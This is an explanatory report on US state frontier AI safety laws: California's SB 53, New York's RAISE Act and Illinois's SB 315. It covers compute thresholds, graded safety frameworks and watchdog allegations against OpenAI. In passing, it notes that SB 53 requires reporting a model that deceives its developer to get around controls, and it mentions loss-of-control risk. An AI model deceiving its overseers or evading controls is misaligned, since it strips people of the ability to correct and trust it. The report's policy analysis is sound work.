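Both objections also apply to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. It too singles out models by the scale of their training, regardless of whether they are used to screen tenants or write poetry. So the objections can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The clearest differences are that SB 53 requires far less of developers and that its author could cite a report by experts Newsom himself had chosen.

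### The working group and "trust but verify"

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading figures in AI to help the state, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports. Three people led the working group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

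The group was trying to solve what researchers call the evidence dilemma. If a legislature acts early, it may impose useless rules, but if it waits for proof, the harm may come first. The group argued that the state should get the missing evidence by requiring frontier developers to share what they know about their models' capabilities, since they know more than anyone else. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because cigarette companies had known that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it.

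The report did not endorse any bill, but it made recommendations that legislators could turn into clauses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written in September, quotes several of them. The group said policymakers should concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what older technologies such as search engines already create. Incident reporting should be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Whistleblower protection should cover more than breaches of the law, because a company may break its own safety policy without doing anything illegal. The group also stressed independent evaluation and wanted governments to be able to update the thresholds that determine which models a law covers.

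This approach became known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The report is partly an originator's account of the idea, since Cuéllar is among its many contributors, but it concludes that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure the government is told enough about serious incidents.

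Newsom had asked for a bill based on evidence, and his expert working group also found some support for Wiener's view of the danger. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the group's final report found that evidence about weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft.

### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new release, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses, languages and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, have further duties.

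The law requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. In its transparency reports, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part.

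The state does not set a standard for any of this, but it can hold a developer to its own framework. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company skips the test, but a company that never promised one breaks no rule by releasing a similar model untested. This gives developers some reason to promise less. Publication gives them a reason to promise more, since customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the frameworks.

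Some of the most serious risks may appear before a model is released, when only the developer's staff can use it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Wiener's office describes the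 requirement to report such deception as the first of its kind in the world.

The law's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them every month on the investigation. These protections may be one of the law's more useful checks, because the state would otherwise depend heavily on what companies choose to report about themselves.

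SB 53 also has provisions to limit conflict with federal and local rules. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal rule on incidents in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, and cities and counties in California can't write their own rules for frontier models. SB 53 requires less detail than the EU AI Act but more public disclosure, since European developers send their safety plans privately to a regulator.

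SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes. A developer that follows its framework and reports on time has complied with the statute, even if its model later helps someone kill people. Existing negligence law may still apply.

### How legislators narrowed SB 53

SB 53 also became weaker in the summer of 2025. In July the Assembly committee added several provisions from the working group's recommendations, including outside audits. By the time the committee examined the bill again in September, legislators had removed or reduced many of its requirements. The table compares the bill as amended in July with the final text. The July edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the amended bill.

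| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Models covered | All of a large developer's foundation models | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Changes to the law's scope | Attorney general could redefine "large developer" | Department of Technology can only advise the legislature |
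| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The most important change was the removal of the audit requirement. The committee had set 2030 as the start date for audits because few AI auditors existed and the profession would need time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, which is the simplest way to carry out the "verify" half of the working group's formula. Under the final law, a large developer must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments, but it may report that none did.

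The new revenue threshold spared companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the heavier duties. It also moved the bill further from the advice of the working group, which had recommended against standard thresholds based on a company's size. The September version also covered fewer models. Under the July version, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations would have had duties for its smaller foundation models too. The September version left those out, so a large company can now release a smaller but dangerous model without a transparency report.

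The definitions contain other, less obvious cuts. The July list of dangerous capabilities included helping with a cyberattack. Under the final definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed a model step by step to break into a hospital's computers, the attack would probably fall outside that clause, however much damage it did. Legislators also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to cases where harm actually occurs.

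One change broadened the law by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July version to more than 50 in the final version.

The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing to concerns among the bill's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected that a company could face a $1 million penalty for a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also argued that a small company could build a dangerous model and escape the main duties. That objection is odd from groups that also wanted lighter rules, but the working group had made the same point about China's DeepSeek.

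Anthropic supported SB 53 without the doubts it had expressed about SB 1047. It preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. Its best argument was that companies might be tempted to cut back their voluntary safety work as competition grew, and that a law would stop any of them from gaining an advantage by doing so.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules. That is a good reason to let developers choose their own tests, but not to drop the audits, since the auditors would have checked each company against a protocol the company could rewrite whenever the technology changed.

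The penalty is also small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the leading firms. SB 1047 would have allowed at least ten times as much for a first violation that caused harm. Under SB 53, a company may fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine.

### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. That version was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was, because it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. California's Assembly committee noted that the New York bill gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allowed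 penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require a transparency report for each released model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. As is common in New York, she signed it after legislative leaders had promised to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the bill with wording based on California's SB 53. They removed the release ban, placed the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

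Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for two of the country's leading technology states. Developers benefit because they can write one framework for both. The common benchmark also meant that New York's law started from the compromises California's legislators had made with their own opponents.

New York still went further by keeping the 72-hour deadline and creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers. California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, mostly receives and reviews reports. A dedicated office is more likely to notice when a framework is vague or a company's reports do not match its behaviour. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how actively New York will use it.

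### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the law mostly follows California's, with the same computation threshold and similar duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. But it also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

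The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously in May, and the Senate almost unanimously. OpenAI endorsed it as one of the country's strongest frontier safety laws. Two years earlier, the company had opposed SB 1047 and argued that regulation belonged to the federal government. One likely reason for the change is that SB 315 required much less than SB 1047 and added only one major duty to those OpenAI already had in California. On the day the House voted, the company published a governance framework designed to fit the rules of all three states.

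The law also applies to developers based elsewhere if people in Illinois can use their models, so the audit requirement covers almost every major frontier developer, including those in California. The legislature of a state with few frontier companies has thus imposed a check that California's legislators gave up. The audits will be useful only if auditors have enough access and skill to find problems and don't depend too much on the companies that pay them.

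California's legislators have worked on outside assessment separately from SB 53. In its 2025 form, SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and it would have given developers some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That protection would reward companies for accepting scrutiny, but certifiers that compete for customers may be tempted to set easy standards. The companies most in need of an audit could also opt out.

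The 2025 text of AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to join a public state register before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report auditors for misconduct. Although a register can't create an auditing profession, it could help companies and officials tell qualified auditors from opportunists. That would address part of the concern that led Bauer-Kahan's committee to postpone SB 53's audits until 2030.

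Newsom has since moved towards the kind of law he vetoed. In November 2026 he proposed compulsory outside oversight and emergency shutdown powers, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). For now, the three state laws compare as follows.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Signed September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026 |
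| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Main disclosure duties | Safety framework, transparency reports and confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Safety framework and transparency reports | Safety framework and transparency reports |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
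| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year for large frontier developers |

California and New York both leave lawsuits to their attorneys general. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, while in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

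## How do the laws decide which models and companies are covered?

The EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all use the amount of computation used to train a model to decide whether their strictest rules for models apply. The three American states also consider the developer's revenue. Computation is a good first filter because a developer can calculate it before training begins. But it is becoming a worse guide to which models are dangerous, and of the five, only the EU lets a regulator apply the strictest rules to a dangerous model below the computation threshold.

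### Counting a model's training computation

A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers usually estimate the computation needed to train a model with a simple formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from how a model learns. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, the usual unit for measuring computation.

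For example, Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives a training compute of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than half of California's 10^26.

A regulator could check this estimate against the hardware used. Meta reported using Nvidia H100 chips for a total of about 30.8 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and Meta achieved roughly 40% of that speed, which gives about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates differ by around a sixth, which seldom matters when the European and American thresholds are ten times apart. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025)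 allow both methods.

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model well above the threshold.

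### The thresholds in five jurisdictions

| | Computation threshold | Revenue test | Later training | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | Counts towards the total; an outside company that adds more than a third of the original computation becomes a provider itself | The Commission |
| California | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | The developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count | The legislature, with yearly official advice from 2027 |
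| New York | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | The legislature, with yearly official advice from 2028 |
| Illinois | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | The legislature, with yearly official advice from 2029 |
| South Korea | At least 10^26, plus further criteria | None for the safety duties | Cumulative training computation counts | The government, by decree |

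New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives large developers until January 2028 to publish a safety framework.

**South Korea.** The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU Act, it regulates both uses of AI and large models in one statute. Companies must manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers of models above the computation threshold must also identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and be ready to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

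The Korean safety duties apply only to systems that pass 10^26 FLOP and also meet criteria in the government's decree about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. These criteria exempt large but harmless systems, but they also make developers less sure whether the rules apply to them. Revenue matters only for a separate rule that requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

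The American laws add together the computing power used in a model's first training run and in later training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. California and New York count the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. A start-up that downloads someone else's frontier model and retrains it slightly on medical records therefore very probably isn't a frontier developer in those states. The Illinois definition is a little less clear. An amendment published by the Illinois General Assembly included an explicit sentence that an outside company is covered only if it meets the definition for its own modified version, but the enacted definition leaves that sentence out.

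The current text of the EU Act, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The Commission can do so without a new law, although Parliament or the Council can object. Thresholds in the American states are slower to change. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, the new office can write rules to implement the law, but it has no express power to change the definition of a frontier model and can only recommend changes in its yearly report. If 10^26 turns out to be the wrong figure, three legislatures will have to agree on a replacement, or developers will face different thresholds in different states.

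The EU also has a lower tier for general-purpose models without systemic risk. To decide which models belong in it, the Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. This amount of compute is typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, about 17 trillion tokens by the formula above. The Commission changed the figure it had first proposed after a public consultation, because academics and non-profit groups had built some of its small example models only for research.

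In this lower tier, whether a model counts as general-purpose also depends on what it can do. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, and a smaller model can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they explain how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

### The case for computation

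The best reason to use computation is that it can be used to tell early which models are covered. California's law applies to a developer once it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 FLOP, before anyone can test what the finished model can do. Early coverage matters for rules about model theft and about a company's own use of an unreleased model.

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, requires California's Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the law's definitions, whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the calculation is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training computation does well on the first two criteria. Outsiders can verify it only if they know the model's size and training data or can see records of the hardware, and many companies now publish neither.

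Computation also roughly tracks capability. A model generally improves when it has more parameters and learns from more data, and the formula combines both in a single number. The European Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability but considers it the most suitable one available.

Finally, a computation threshold spares most small developers, such as university departments and firms that fine-tune models for dentists, because reaching it costs so much. At the speed Meta achieved, 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million hours on H100 chips. If an hour costs $2, the total is about $140 million, not counting researchers' pay.

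This protection will weaken as chips improve. The research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold by June 2025. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The revenue test will still protect small companies from the heavier American duties. The EU has no revenue test, so a company whose model passes 10^25 without being especially capable has to contest the presumption.

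### Where computation misleads

Developers keep improving their algorithms, so reaching the same performance takes less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the amount needed to reach a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP would need only about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of five to 14 months per halving, and it is based on how well models predict text rather than how dangerous they are.

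Even so, a fixed threshold will cover more models that are nowhere near the frontier as chips get cheaper. As algorithms improve, it will also miss models that can do things only a frontier model could do when legislators chose the number. Regular updates can't fix both problems without some other test, because a higher threshold would miss more of these capable models and a lower one would cover more models far from the frontier.

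Most of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now put much more effort into the reinforcement learning that follows. The model attempts many math or programming problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training computation for GPT-5, released that August, than for GPT-4.5, released in February. But GPT-5 did better on most tests. Epoch attributed this to additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model, which it said had helped more than another enormous pre-training run would have. OpenAI did not publish the training computation for either model, so outsiders can't be sure whether GPT-5 exceeds California's threshold.

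A company's newest and most capable model is not always the one trained with the most computation. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but took less computation to train, even counting reinforcement learning, as the American laws do. If it took less than 10^26 operations, OpenAI could have released it without the transparency report that SB 53 would have required for GPT-4.5. OpenAI would still have been a frontier developer because of its other models, but California's legislators had removed the provision that covered all of a large developer's foundation models. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5, so the drop may be temporary.

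**Computation at the time of use.** A model can also do better if it uses more computation to answer a question. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose as the model had more time to reason. None of the five laws counts this computation towards its threshold. A customer with a large budget could therefore get better results from a model than one would expect from the computation used to train it.

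Counting the computation used to run a model would create other problems. Customers control how long the model works, and the total would keep growing with the model's popularity. A chatbot that answers millions of requests for recipes could pass the threshold while a more dangerous model with few users stayed below it. It makes more sense to test models with as much computation as a determined attacker could afford than to add up everyone's use.

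In distillation, a developer trains a small model on answers from a large one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, produced with the help of its R1 reasoning model, to train several smaller models. It reported that one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Training the small model takes far less computation because much of the learning was already done in training the large one.

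New York's legislators foresaw this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the original RAISE Act treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendments removed this rule. One weakness of the rule was that a distilled model may cost less than $5 million. But it addressed a real gap, and New York dropped it mainly for consistency with California.

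The EU has partly covered the gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a smaller variant of a model still counts as general-purpose if the larger variant met the test, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Act also counts the computation a developer uses to produce synthetic training data. Neither rule automatically puts a small model in the upper tier, though the Commission could designate it as belonging there.

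Computation is least reliable as a guide to specialised models, such as biological ones. Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, was trained on DNA instead of ordinary text. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 2% of California's threshold.

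*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King et al., 2025) reports using the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses don't infect people and could help treat bacterial infections. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, but the model is public, so someone could try to retrain it on those viruses.

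Evo 2 would probably fall outside the American frontier laws even if its developers had used 100 times as much computation. Those laws cover only models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality and adaptable to many different tasks. Evo 2 would also fail the Commission's test for a general-purpose model, because it generates DNA rather than language, images or video. Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force, had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Evo 2 used more than 20 times that many. None of the five laws has a similar rule.

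### Alternatives to computation

Laws could instead cover models based on tests of what they can do. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons might bring in Evo 2 or a distilled model, and it would leave out a huge model that writes only poetry. But developers would have to run the test to find out whether the law applied to them, so even small firms would bear some of the cost. The result would also come only after the model existed and could be stolen.

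Capability tests can flag models that add little danger and miss ones that are dangerous. A model may do well on a virology exam by repeating what is in textbooks, which gives a would-be terrorist little more than a library would. It may also fail because the testers didn't give it the right tools or instructions. Developers would also have a reason to test badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning about laws that discourage companies from looking for dangerous capabilities applies here.

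The EU sensibly uses both computation and capability to decide which models are covered. It presumes that a model trained with more than a set amount of computation is highly capable, which gives developers a clear number to plan around, but a developer can then argue that its model is less capable than presumed.

A law can also let a regulator name the models it considers dangerous. The European Commission can do this for a model trained with less than 10^25 operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists factors the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training computation. The Commission also considers a model's reach, and presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use the model. Designation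 could cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's without lowering the threshold for everyone else.

But a regulator can designate only models it knows about, and gathering the evidence may take months. The regulator might also designate a model with modest capabilities because many firms use it to summarise emails. The greater danger is favouritism. American officials restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without publishing their criteria, and a company in that position can't tell whether it has been treated the same as its rivals. The EU reduces this danger by publishing its criteria and letting companies challenge decisions, though this also slows designation.

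Legislators could instead base coverage on how much a developer spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a threshold of $1 billion a year on AI research, which would cover a company such as OpenAI however much computation it used for a particular model. This would avoid the problem with GPT-5 and also cover models that the company never releases. But if the law defined AI research loosely, it would also cover a car manufacturer that spends billions on self-driving vehicles.

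Spending is a better test than revenue for a company that has raised a lot of money but sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If such a company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the American states would require it to report incidents but not to write a safety framework, because its revenue would be too low. The original RAISE Act would have covered it because that version tested spending.

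A spending test for individual models is much easier to escape than one for whole companies. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, a figure that assumes rented chips and excludes earlier research and experiments. V3 would fall far below a threshold of $100 million per model. A threshold based on a company's total AI spending would come closer to covering DeepSeek, but it would still not cover the Arc Institute or anyone who cheaply distils a small model from a large one.

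The most promising approach is to combine these tests, since they fail in different cases. The main duties should fall on companies that spend heavily on AI, and should cover all of their most capable models. Other developers could still use computation to tell when they were approaching the frontier. A regulator could then use published criteria to designate the occasional efficient model that both tests missed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly did this by combining computation with revenue and spending, but it would still not have required audits for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

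### Do rules for the largest models give false security?

Newsom objected that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security by leaving out smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. Later developments support his point that such models might be just as dangerous. Evo 2, a small, specialised model, can do biological work that general-purpose models of its time were not designed to do. Distillation and better algorithms have also given much smaller models abilities that once required a very large one.

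The evidence for false security is weaker. Newsom would be right about that only if people became less careful because they believed the law had dealt with the problem. California's legislators did not encourage this belief. In the findings of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, they acknowledge that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

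Rules for the largest models also provide some protection against smaller ones. General-purpose abilities usually appear first in the most expensive models and reach cheaper ones a year or two later. If a frontier developer has to report that its model can help a novice make a pathogen, governments have some time to prepare before many other people can build a model that does the same. They could use that time to require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders, which would help against designs from any model. The warning is much less useful if officials don't act on it.

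This argument does not work for biological models, because their abilities need not appear in a large language model first. Newsom's objection is strongest for these models, and a separate threshold for models trained on biological data would answer it better than a lower threshold for everyone. The separate threshold would need an exemption or very light duties for ordinary research, because most people who use such models are trying to understand or cure diseases. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, but it must keep them focused on the frontier and on well-resourced developers, so the legislature may have to take up biological models itself.

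## Have the laws changed what AI companies do?

The laws have clearly changed what frontier developers publish. There is much less evidence that they have changed how developers test and release models, and nobody has shown that they have made a catastrophe less likely.

Evidence for one of these effects doesn't establish the next. A developer might skip the tests that its safety framework promises, or do them badly. Even a good test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon reduces the risk only if the company acts on an alarming result and a would-be terrorist can't switch to another company's model.

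It is also hard to tell which documents exist because of the laws, since voluntary frameworks came first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before Newsom signed SB 53, AI companies promised governments to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that by the end of 2025 twelve companies had kept the promise and six others, including Mistral, had not. Comparing these companies with similar ones outside the laws would help, but few exist. Alibaba and DeepSeek made no promise at Seoul and published no framework, but they differ from American developers in too many other ways.

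### What the frameworks promise

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries with longer experience of preventing disasters, such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for a reasonably detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for one that met the highest standard, with less credit for tentative wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will".

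The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20%, xAI at 16% and Cohere at 8%. The last column of the table shows the score of a hypothetical framework that copies the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding what is acceptable | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
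| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The typical company could therefore have tripled its score without inventing anything new.

Almost no company explained how it would look for dangers that nobody had yet identified. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company could, for example, name a number of deaths and state how likely it would allow them to be, but most frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Companies mostly addressed loss of control by describing research they hoped to do rather than safeguards. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audits, and only Anthropic's described a role like a chief risk officer in detail.

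A score of 18% sounds worse than it is, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. The rankings also depend on what is assessed. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

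A more serious limitation is that the study measures only what companies wrote, not what they did. A careless company with a long document would score higher than a careful one with a short document. xAI, for example, had promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them.

The study graded documents from before SB 53 took effect, so it is most useful as a baseline for the law. Applying the same 65 criteria to the 2026 frameworks would show whether the promises had become firmer, but no one appears to have done this yet.

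### Frameworks written for regulators

The best evidence that the laws changed anything comes from two newer documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Both companies also kept their older voluntary policies.

The laws have clearly influenced OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess. Its definition of severe harm uses SB 53's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes no assessment of loss of control (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law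 with latest model releases*). If the group is right, regulation led OpenAI to make a public commitment on one of the dangers that safety advocates fear most.

But many of the commitments are weak. OpenAI says that it uses its risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that it "may" consult outside experts. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's compliance document defines levels of risk without tying them to binding safeguards, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy has no legal force. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, but Stelling and colleagues also judged Anthropic's older policy more comprehensive than the compliance document.

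SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it lies about following its voluntary policy, though it can still change the policy.

Outsiders may also be underestimating what companies have promised in Europe. OpenAI describes its public document as a summary of the framework it uses to comply with the EU Code, which requires companies to send the full version to the AI Office. Only the company and the regulator can tell whether the full version is stricter.

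### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cyber capability OpenAI had rated as high. The group argued that this rating obliged OpenAI, under the Preparedness Framework, to add safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Gallagher adds that OpenAI had no robust way to test for that kind of independence, which makes its answer less reassuring.

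In September the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. This time the complaint concerned the new Governance Framework, which sets out three tiers of risk. OpenAI had not published a risk tier for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, Forlini reports. The system cards, the safety reports published with OpenAI's models, also had no sections corresponding to the framework's four risks. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had instead published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, including one that placed Astra at the highest level of cyber risk.

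The missing tiers are the weaker part of the complaint. In its framework, OpenAI promises to "publish details of these assessments" when a model launches, but it doesn't explicitly promise to publish a tier. A company could describe a model's hacking skills in detail without calling the model tier 2 or tier 3.

The complaint about loss of control is stronger. OpenAI says in its framework that it estimates the likelihood and severity of such harm, and that it reviews the tiers for every category before accepting the remaining risk. SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. So if OpenAI assessed loss of control, it should have summarised the results, and if it made no assessment, it seems to have departed from its own framework. OpenAI could reply that it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", or that some material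 in its system cards counts as the assessment. A court would have to decide, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as violating a framework.

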